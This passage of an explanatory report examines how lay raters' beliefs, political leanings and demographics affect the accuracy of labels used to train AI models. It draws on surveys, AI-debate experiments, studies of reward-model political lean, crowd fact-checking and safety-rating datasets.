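Disagreements between lay people and experts should be easier to interpret in science, where research often shows which group is right. Most scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and a rater who believes otherwise may reject an accurate answer. But researchers disagree about whether AI systems could ever have experiences, so there is no agreed answer to check labels against. Few lay people have heard of mirror molecules, laboratory-made mirror images of biological molecules, so a rater judging an answer about them probably knows little beyond what the answer says.

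### Where the public and scientists disagree

Surveys that ask scientists and the public the same questions can help a developer spot a problem subject before collecting labels. AGES's *Risikobarometer 2024* (2024), a survey by the Austrian Agency for Health and Food Safety, compared the agency's experts with the public and several professions. Food Safety News' *Austrian risk survey assesses food concerns* (2025) gives the share of 105 citizens and 75 experts who considered each item a probable risk to health.

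| Possible risk | Public | Agency experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food | 71% | 14% | 57 points |
| Pesticide residues in food | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| Materials in contact with food | 77% | 45% | 32 points |
| Pathogens in food | 67% | 65% | 2 points |

The samples are small, so each gap is uncertain by roughly 12 to 14 points in either direction, but that is precise enough to set priorities. A developer about to collect labels on food safety should check the ones on GM food first, because most raters from the general public will probably start out favouring answers that warn against GM food.

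Hiring educated raters may not solve the problem. In the same survey, 44% of doctors and 46% of veterinarians considered GM food a probable risk, about midway between the public and the agency's experts. Journalists, at 35%, were closer to the experts than doctors were.

Part of the gap may come from how people understand the question. AGES explains that its experts count a contaminant or an approved pesticide in food as a risk only when it exceeds a limit, taking concentration and exposure into account. Someone who calls pesticide residues a probable risk may mean only that pesticides can be poisonous, which is true. The same person might still choose correctly between two answers about whether a particular apple is safe to eat. The experts were also far from unanimous about residues, so their majority view is a poor standard for judging which answers are correct.

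Dutch surveys show a milder version of the same pattern. *From perception to behaviour* (2026) compared consumers with experts in 2009, 2018 and 2024, and found that consumers rated chemical risks higher than experts did. In 2024, consumers ranked environmental contaminants above food poisoning, while experts ranked food poisoning second. But consumers have named an unhealthy diet as the main food risk since 2018, as experts did in all three years. A list of subjects where labels are suspect therefore needs updating, because the public sometimes comes to agree with experts.

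Opinion on climate change has moved less. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 87% of surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science attributed climate change to human activity, compared with 50% of American adults. The figure for adults was 48% in Pew's survey of May 2026, which NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* summarises. The scientists in the earlier survey came from every discipline, and Pew now says almost all climate scientists agree, so the public is probably further from the specialists than the earlier comparison suggests.

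Other gaps between scientists and the public reflect different priorities. In Pew Research Center's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey*, 65% of the scientists and 45% of the public favoured building more nuclear power plants, while 32% of the scientists and 52% of the public favoured more offshore drilling. Scientists may know more about reactors and oil spills, but these answers also depend on how people weigh cost, safety and the environment. A developer who counted the public's answers as errors would mistake those priorities for a lack of knowledge.

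Raters may have trouble looking up even settled science. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) once said on its website that vaccines have no link to autism. It then revised the page to say that this claim was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. A rater who checked the revised page would have found support for the less accurate answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that 52% of American adults felt closer to the original statement and 30% to the revised one, while 18% were unsure.

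### General beliefs and specific claims

A developer might respond by hiring only raters who accept the scientific consensus, but that would exclude many people. According to Scientific American's *‘Staggering’ number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines*, more than two in three of the over 16,000 people surveyed in 16 countries accepted at least one health claim that research doesn't support. Excluding so many people is justified only if general beliefs affect how well people judge specific claims.

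In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These judges assessed 121 true or false claims from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers chose hard claims, for which the wrong answer was plausible and the wording didn't hint at the right one.

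Before receiving any help in the debate sessions, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. The sample claims may explain why the difference was so small. An opinion about vaccines is little help in judging whether men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, or whether droplets from talking can stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. A mainstream view could sometimes even mislead. Someone who trusts masks in general may be more reluctant than a sceptic to accept another of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks do.

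Replacing the sceptics with mainstream judges would have done little to improve accuracy on these claims, and both groups needed to know more about the subject. The comparison is imprecise, because it rests on 448 sessions by 51 people. Sceptics might still judge claims about vaccine safety less accurately than others, since those claims depend directly on the disputed belief.

### One adviser or two

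The researchers also tested two ways of helping judges. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was right about half the time. Both formats lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The models could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, but judges could not see these sources and had to rely on the arguments.

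Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser's overall effect was small because large increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

| Judge's first verdict | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
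| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after an adviser argued against it. Across all rows, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong, so they accepted 63% of the false positions the adviser defended.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formats and describes the single adviser as a simulation of the signal in RLHF. A rater in an ordinary labelling job also reads a model's case for an answer without a reply from anyone who has a reason to expose its flaws. If both answers in a pair contain the same mistake, which can easily happen when one model writes both, the rater is in much the same position as a judge with a wrong adviser.

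The comparison fails when the two answers conflict, because the rater then knows that at least one is wrong, as a judge in a debate does. Unlike in a debate, though, neither answer rebuts the other. Raters also usually can't question the model for three rounds. And they choose the answer that is better overall, so tone and length can affect the label even when they know which answer is true.

The adviser in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a good model would be on most factual questions. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 79% of claims correctly, which is better than they did after debates. Advice and debate would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. But judges would still accept 63% of the better adviser's mistakes, which are the cases where a developer most needs the labels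 to correct the model.

Some of debate's advantage may also come from how the judges were chosen. All 68 did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those people might have done better with a single adviser too, and by then they had practice. Their initial accuracy was only about two points higher than in the consultancy sessions, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at following an argument. The seven-point improvement during the debates is more reliable than the ten-point difference between the two formats' final scores, because it compares the same judges' verdicts before and after debate.

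Judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. Reporting 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

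### Developments that few people know about

Nearly everyone had some opinion about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, including mirror molecules, controlled nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and exascale computers (which perform a billion billion calculations per second). They analysed judgments from 507 people, who each considered one question.

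Participants first chose between two opposing general statements, such as that humans have or have not achieved controlled fusion on Earth. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. For fusion, one was that a European reactor had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the other was that the reactor had failed to generate any plasma. After reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose between the specific statements again.

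Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered it again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The difference between the formats is clearer in the number of people who changed their minds.

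| Format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

A single adviser was about as likely to talk people out of a correct answer as out of a wrong one, whereas debate mostly changed the minds of people who were wrong.

The starting figures don't estimate how much the public knows about these subjects. Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, to measure persuasion in both directions. Responses were fairly evenly split to begin with, and where they weren't, the researchers randomly removed some from the larger group. They also wrote the false statements to be plausible. With different topics or false statements that were easier to reject, the same participants could have started with much higher scores.

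Debate helps less when more people are right to begin with. If people changed their minds at the rates in the table, debate would raise accuracy from 41% to 58%, but accuracy would stay the same in a group that began 77% right, because as many people would switch to the wrong answer as to the right one. The rates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 debates give nearly the same break-even point, about 76%. These rates might not hold for easier questions, where people who know the answer should be harder to mislead. Debates also worked better on reading questions, where advisers could quote a text that contained the answer. Still, a developer should measure raters' unaided accuracy before adding debate to a labelling job, because debate could waste time or even lower accuracy where raters already do well.

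Carro and colleagues also combined judgments by voting. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence. The weighted vote was right in 33 groups (45.8%) before the debate and 47 (65.3%) afterwards. Simple majority voting was right in 31 and then 45, so weighting added only two correct groups each time, and most of the improvement came from the debate. Before the debate, voting gave the wrong answer in more than half the groups, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when individuals are right less than half the time.

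In a separate condition, people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discarding less confident judgments was more effective. Among people who had read a debate about the question they answered, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported confidence of at least 75. A developer could use such a filter after debates, but probably not after advice from a single adviser, which raised confidence without raising accuracy.

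The researchers took the answer key's true statements from reliable sources, but no expert in the relevant fields checked them. One general statement counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Its truth depends on whether simple printed tissue counts as an organ, and a well-informed participant could reasonably have judged that it doesn't.

For recorded facts like these, it may be better not to ask lay people at all. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges. Without reading a debate, the models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time, far more often than people did even after reading one. Debate raised the accuracy of some models and lowered that of others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The experiment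 didn't test the harder problem of new findings that neither raters nor models know about.

### From a belief to a label

The two experiments show why the share of people who hold a mistaken belief can't be used as an error rate for labels. General beliefs made almost no difference to accuracy on the COVID-19 claims but a large difference on the unfamiliar developments. In the three experiments without group discussion, people with the right general belief initially chose the right specific statement 65% of the time, compared with 29% for people with the wrong belief. Carro and colleagues designed the statements to produce this link by making each false one fit the false general view.

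If a share s of raters hold the right general belief, their average accuracy is

s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀,

where a₁ is the accuracy of raters with the right belief and a₀ that of raters with the wrong one. The table applies the rates from the two experiments to three imaginary groups of raters.

| Raters with the right general belief | Accuracy if claims follow from the belief | Accuracy if claims mostly don't |
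|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 47% | 63% |
| 80% | 58% | 64% |

About half of American adults accept that human activity is the main cause of global warming. If American adults labelled answers about that cause, the middle row suggests that accuracy could fall below one half. If they labelled answers about how a heat pump works or how scientists date ice cores, their views on the cause might hardly matter. Which situation applies depends on what users ask, so a developer can't determine it from an opinion survey. Reading a sample of real prompts would show how many involve the disputed belief.

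The table also doesn't account for how the answers are worded. A rater who doubts that humans are warming the planet may still prefer a well-explained accurate answer to a clumsy false one. A polished false answer may also persuade raters who accept the consensus, as sometimes happened to crowdworkers with the harder everyday misconceptions.

### Questions that scientists dispute

The public can disagree with experts just as much when nobody knows the answer. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) found that 95% of 6,114 participants thought intelligent aliens definitely or probably exist, compared with about 58% of experts. The gap between American scientists and the public on climate change was also 37 points in 2015. The public's view on climate conflicts with strong evidence, but its view on aliens may turn out to be right.

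These participants were unusually interested in science, and about two-thirds described themselves as very or extremely engaged with it. Those who were more engaged tended to believe more strongly in intelligent aliens. Choosing raters for their interest in science could therefore move labels further from expert opinion on some questions.

Agreement between experts and the public can be equally uninformative. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems have subjective experience now, but more likely than not that some will by the end of the century. A developer who looked only for gaps between expert and public opinion would not flag this question, even though no one can yet check whether a label on it is correct.

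On such questions, an answer can still describe the state of knowledge accurately or inaccurately. If one answer says scientists have established that intelligent aliens exist and another says experts are divided, the second is better, and a survey of experts can verify this. Raters may be fairly good at judging this. In the alien survey, 95% of participants were believers, but on average participants estimated that 68% of experts were, which was only about nine points too high. Asking raters which answer better reflects what scientists think might therefore work better than asking which is true, but the survey didn't test this with pairs of answers.

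Lay raters may favour the answer that sounds more certain. In *Generics in science communication*, lay people, most of whom had university degrees, rated scientific conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than scientists did. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* found that the public tended to see science almost as a machine for producing truths, while scientists added reservations about bias and the limits of their methods. Neither study asked people to choose between answers, but a developer could do so cheaply, using questions on which a survey has measured how far experts disagree. The test would count how often raters choose an answer that reports the disagreement over one that presents a single view as settled.

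## Politics

More evidence often can't settle a political dispute the way it may one day settle a scientific one, because people who agree on all the facts can still want different things. Many political statements mix factual claims with value judgments, and a label can be accurate or inaccurate only about the factual claims.

The first half of the statement "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money" is mostly factual. Subsidies change what energy companies build and charge, and economists can estimate by how much. The second half depends on how much the subsidies achieve per dollar, which is also factual, and on how much that achievement is worth, which is a value judgment. Two people could agree that a subsidy prevents one tonne of carbon emissions for every $80 spent and still disagree about whether it is a waste. If one answer puts the cost at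 $80 and another at $8, a labeler can pick the more accurate figure, but if the answers disagree only about whether $80 is too much, neither is more accurate.

The division is rarely this neat. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that people's values affect which sources they trust, and that learning what a policy does can change their values. But a developer can still use a rough division to decide which claims to check.

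### The political lean of reward models

The subsidy statement comes from a dataset by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. They then scored the statements with three public reward models trained on human preferences, and all three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

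To find out whether the lean came from people's preferences, the researchers also trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left, whether they were trained on preferences or on truth, although the three preference-trained models also differed in their training data.

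The lean varied by topic. The paper reports a main effect for political leaning and a coefficient for each topic's difference from that effect, so a topic's lean is the sum of the two. For the preference-trained models, the main effect is −0.516, where negative numbers favour the left. The coefficient for taxation is +0.641, so the lean on that topic is about +0.13. The coefficient for climate change is −0.855, so the lean is about −1.37. The table gives these sums for several topics.

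| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The coefficients alone give the wrong direction for some topics. The preference-trained models clearly lean left on the death penalty, for example, although their coefficient of +0.03 looks like a slight lean to the right. Taxation is the only one of the 15 listed topics on which they lean right, and the paper's standard errors suggest that this lean (+0.13) is only about one standard error from zero. The two columns are not on a common scale, so the smaller numbers in the right-hand column don't show that training on truthfulness reduces the lean.

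### What could explain the lean

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean of the models trained on truthfulness datasets. The first was that the datasets contained political material. A keyword search followed by manual checks found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. They removed it before training, and the lean remained.

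The second possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words, for instance, a model could learn to penalise those words without learning anything about politics. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model whose only input was short sequences of words. When trained on the facts and falsehoods that language models had written, it leaned the same way as the larger models, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to that of the larger models.

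The remaining possible source of the lean is what the models learned before this training. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Ceron and colleagues, which found that the political content in text used to train language models is mostly left-leaning. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. Training the same Pythia models on randomly swapped labels would help separate the effects, because any remaining lean could not come from learning what is true.

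The statements may also be uneven. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to match the two sides in style and length, but the published prompt contains no such instruction. In the clean energy pair, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is a complaint. A reward model that scored statements based only on positive tone would favour the left-leaning one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style.

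The study can't show which statements were true, because nobody checked them. Many have no truth value, such as those about what the law should allow. Some opposing statements can both be true, since subsidies can create jobs and distort a market at the same time. Where the factual parts conflict, the left-leaning statement may sometimes be more accurate, and a higher score for it would then be correct. This could account for some of the left lean on climate change, where one side is more likely to reject well-established findings, but it is a weaker explanation for labor unions. The scores also come from reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about human labels.

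### Balanced groups as fact-checkers

Experiments on news articles provide more direct evidence about people's judgments, and the results are more encouraging. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 American crowdworkers each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring those that were popular, concerned civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be false. The crowdworkers saw only the headline and first sentence, and spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. Three professional fact-checkers read the same articles in full and researched them.

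The researchers then formed groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and averaged each group's ratings. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When people could see an article's publisher, the average rating from a group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With groups of 22, the correlation reached 0.66.

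This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth's ratings should correlate with the average of the three at about 0.72. A group of 22 lay people therefore came close to matching one fact-checker but probably did not do better. Extrapolating from the results for groups of eight and 22 suggests a correlation of only about 0.3 for one lay person.

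Allen and colleagues also report a figure that resembles label accuracy. A group of 26 people who could see the publisher rated a randomly chosen true article higher than an untrue one 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when all three fact-checkers agreed on an article, and between 74% and 78% otherwise. The groups matched the fact-checkers about equally well on political and nonpolitical articles. But the fact-checkers agreed less with one another on political articles (0.56 versus 0.69), so their ratings were a less reliable standard there.

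Godel, Sanderson and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 popular articles from low-quality sources within three days of publication. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), they report that ordinary and politically balanced groups matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Limiting groups to people with high political knowledge raised the figure only to 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

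The researchers suggest three reasons for the different results. Their articles came only from unreliable sources, whereas Facebook's set included mainstream ones, which lay people find easier to judge. Their articles were also new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old. Finally, their raters received the full article instead of the headline and first sentence. The first two differences matter for AI training because a rater judging an answer about this week's news has little settled evidence, and a false answer may be as fluent as a true one.

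### Why balance helps

Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, though they caution that their sample was not nationally representative. All-Democrat groups still did not do significantly better than politically balanced groups. Partisan errors can cancel in a mixed group if each side is too quick to believe claims that suit it.

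Suppose a true claim is awkward for Republicans, so that Democrats judge it correctly 80% of the time and Republicans 45%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of 26 Republicans would be right about 31% of the time, with ties broken at random. A vote of 13 Republicans and 13 Democrats would be right about 92% of the time. The mixed group would do as well on a true claim equally awkward for Democrats, but a group of only Democrats would usually be wrong.

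Strong political views don't necessarily make someone a poor judge of facts. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) had 2,380 Americans flag posts they believed to be false. People with stronger political motives flagged more posts and showed more bias against the other side, but they were at least as good as others at distinguishing true posts from false ones. The researchers suggest that the wish to be accurate and the wish to help one's side operate separately, so people are most eager to flag posts that are both false and politically unwelcome. This fits the small difference in accuracy between mainstream judges and sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment.

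The positive results depended on several choices that developers may not make in ordinary preference labelling. Allen and colleagues discarded 299 of Facebook's 796 articles because the headline and first sentence made no factual claim. They asked raters about accuracy instead of overall quality, chose which articles each person would rate, balanced the parties and averaged many independent ratings. A developer who collects one label per pair, from a rater whose politics are unknown, gets few of these benefits. Parties are also easier to balance in the United States, where the two are of similar size, than in a country where a large majority could outvote a small minority.

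A politically balanced group of raters does not correct mistakes that both sides make. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined health posts on Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections, in *Beyond the Crowd*. They found that raters often mistook fluent writing for accuracy. Only 73% of the notes that users had rated helpful passed a stricter check of relevance, correctness and helpfulness, though language models did the checking and some of the failures may be their mistakes. A liking for fluent prose is not partisan, so it would not cancel out in a politically mixed group.

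### How opposing sides rate the same AI answers

The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 language models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

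People can agree that an answer is slanted without disliking it, so Stray and colleagues measured approval of AI answers on 20 disputed American policy questions, including ones about abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts and collected 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 people gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval from 0 to 1 among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

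| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

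Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. Grok's were about equally popular with both, but only because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers. Both groups liked answers with a paragraph for each side almost as much as answers that took their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their case.

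These averages show how the make-up of a rater pool could change what a model learns, even if the raters have learned nothing new about the issue. If a pool's average approval determined the reward, the purely liberal answer would beat the purely conservative one if slightly more than half of the raters were on the liberal side. GPT's default answer would beat its balanced answer only if more than about 73% were on the liberal side. The calculation is rough, because people rated answers separately and might choose differently between two shown together.

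Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, so none of this is evidence about label accuracy. Asking raters about other qualities might not help, because ratings of approval, fairness and bias correlated strongly with one another. The paper cites research on news in which ratings of accuracy and fairness also reflected a single general impression. A rater asked whether a political answer is accurate may partly report whether they liked it.

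Stray and colleagues propose that a neutral answer is one that wins as much approval as possible while being equally popular with both sides. They expect this standard to encourage accuracy because people should object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave the question to future work. The standard could fail where one side holds a mistaken belief. For example, if an accurate answer about the cause of global warming scored 0.75 with one side and 0.50 with the other, while a vague answer scored 0.65 and 0.64, the standard would select the vague one. Some participants objected to balanced answers for treating a weak position as serious, although people gave balanced answers very low ratings in only 4% of cases.

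### Testing for even-handedness

Developers now test their models for political bias, partly under political pressure. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Anthropic published its test that November, during what Fortune (2025) described as an intensifying campaign by the Trump administration against "woke AI".

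Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A language model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the tested model refused either request. On equal helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Two LLM judges agreed on at least 92% of individual verdicts, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test.

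OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An LLM judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale where 0 is no bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones.

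Neither test includes an accuracy score. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal, and OpenAI notes that an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct". A model could also look even-handed while being wrong, for example by inventing one impressive statistic for each side of a gun control debate. A model that reports the evidence faithfully could lose points when the evidence favours one side, because Anthropic's judge checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong.

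The difference matters more when developers use such judges in training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a judge that rates each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a left-wing and a right-wing example, with 3 counting as balanced. A separate helpfulness score discourages answers that avoid reaching a conclusion. The middle of the scale may be a reasonable target on a question of values, but on a question of fact its position depends on the two examples. If preventing a tonne of emissions costs $80, and one example gives that figure while the other gives $8, an answer that splits the difference would look balanced but be wrong. A developer can avoid rewarding such answers by checking the figure first, then judging balance only in the discussion of whether the reduction is worth paying for.

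## Safety and offence ratings, and who the raters are

Developers who balance their raters by political party assume that a person's group affects how they label. Researchers have tested the same assumption for age, race, gender, education and country, mostly by asking people whether a text is safe or offensive. They find differences between groups, but a person's group is usually a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular text.

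### Separating the group from the person

A group can look strict because it contains one very strict person, or because its members happened to rate worse texts. To rule out both explanations, researchers have many people rate the same texts, record each person's characteristics, and fit a multilevel model. In simplified form,

rating = average + text + group + person + remainder.

The text term measures how much worse than average everyone finds a text. The group term measures how strict a group is, and the person term measures how strict each member is. The remainder covers everything else, including raters' day-to-day inconsistency. The person term matters because someone who rates 350 conversations supplies 350 ratings but is only one member of their age group.

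Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings for this kind of analysis, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in India and the United States judged 990 of these conversations, with 60–70 ratings for each. A separate group of 123 Americans, recruited to cover several ages and ethnic groups, judged another 350. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for careless work, leaving 104 who had each rated all 350 conversations. These raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating.

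Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to both sets, with 252 raters in all. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With so few raters, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap may not be typical.

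Across all the conversations, race alone had no clear effect once the model accounted for other characteristics. The two results are compatible, because a group can react strongly to a few conversations and much like everyone else to the rest. Combinations of characteristics seemed to matter more. For example, the researchers estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. But the data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, so this estimate depends on very few people.

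Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, and the reverse happened on only 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts had a stricter standard, since random errors would tend to go both ways. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so the disagreement shows how far the crowd departs from company policy, not how often it gets facts wrong.

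### Offence, politeness and preferred models

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people, using samples that matched the American population by sex, age and race. Some people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, while others rated how polite emails were, rewrote emails, or answered questions about a passage. The table gives the estimated differences between groups responding to the same text. The first two columns use a scale from 1 to 5, and the last uses a score from 0 to 1. Differences in brackets were not statistically significant.

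| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | (−0.02) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black and Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 | (+0.06) | −0.15 |
| White and Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | −0.14 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | (0.00) |
| Graduate degree and high school | (+0.05) | −0.14 | +0.06 |

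Most of the differences in offensiveness and politeness are less than a third of a point. They are also less certain than the significance tests imply, because the model has a term for each text but none for each rater. Each rater scored 50 comments for offensiveness. If scores from the same rater have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large, and the difference between Black and Asian raters would not be significant.

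*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covered far more countries. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects or ones that reflected their values. Participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in what they asked.

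The models' rankings varied with where participants came from. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal, and the regional groups were probably not much larger, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

No model suited everyone. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of winning when a participant saw it with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. Non-White participants tended to be worse off when 100 White Americans chose than when a representative sample of 100 chose.

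### Predicting one person

A difference between groups can be real and still be almost useless for predicting how one person will rate a reply. Suppose 30% of group A and 20% of group B would call a certain reply unsafe. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would easily detect the gap, but the best guess for anyone in either group is still "safe". Two people from the same group would agree 63% of the time on average, compared with 62% for two people from different groups. Group membership would explain only about 1.3% of the variation in ratings.

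*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES, POPQUORN and an international dataset on offensive language. No single rater characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Agreement within groups differed from agreement between groups by at most 3.1 percentage points.

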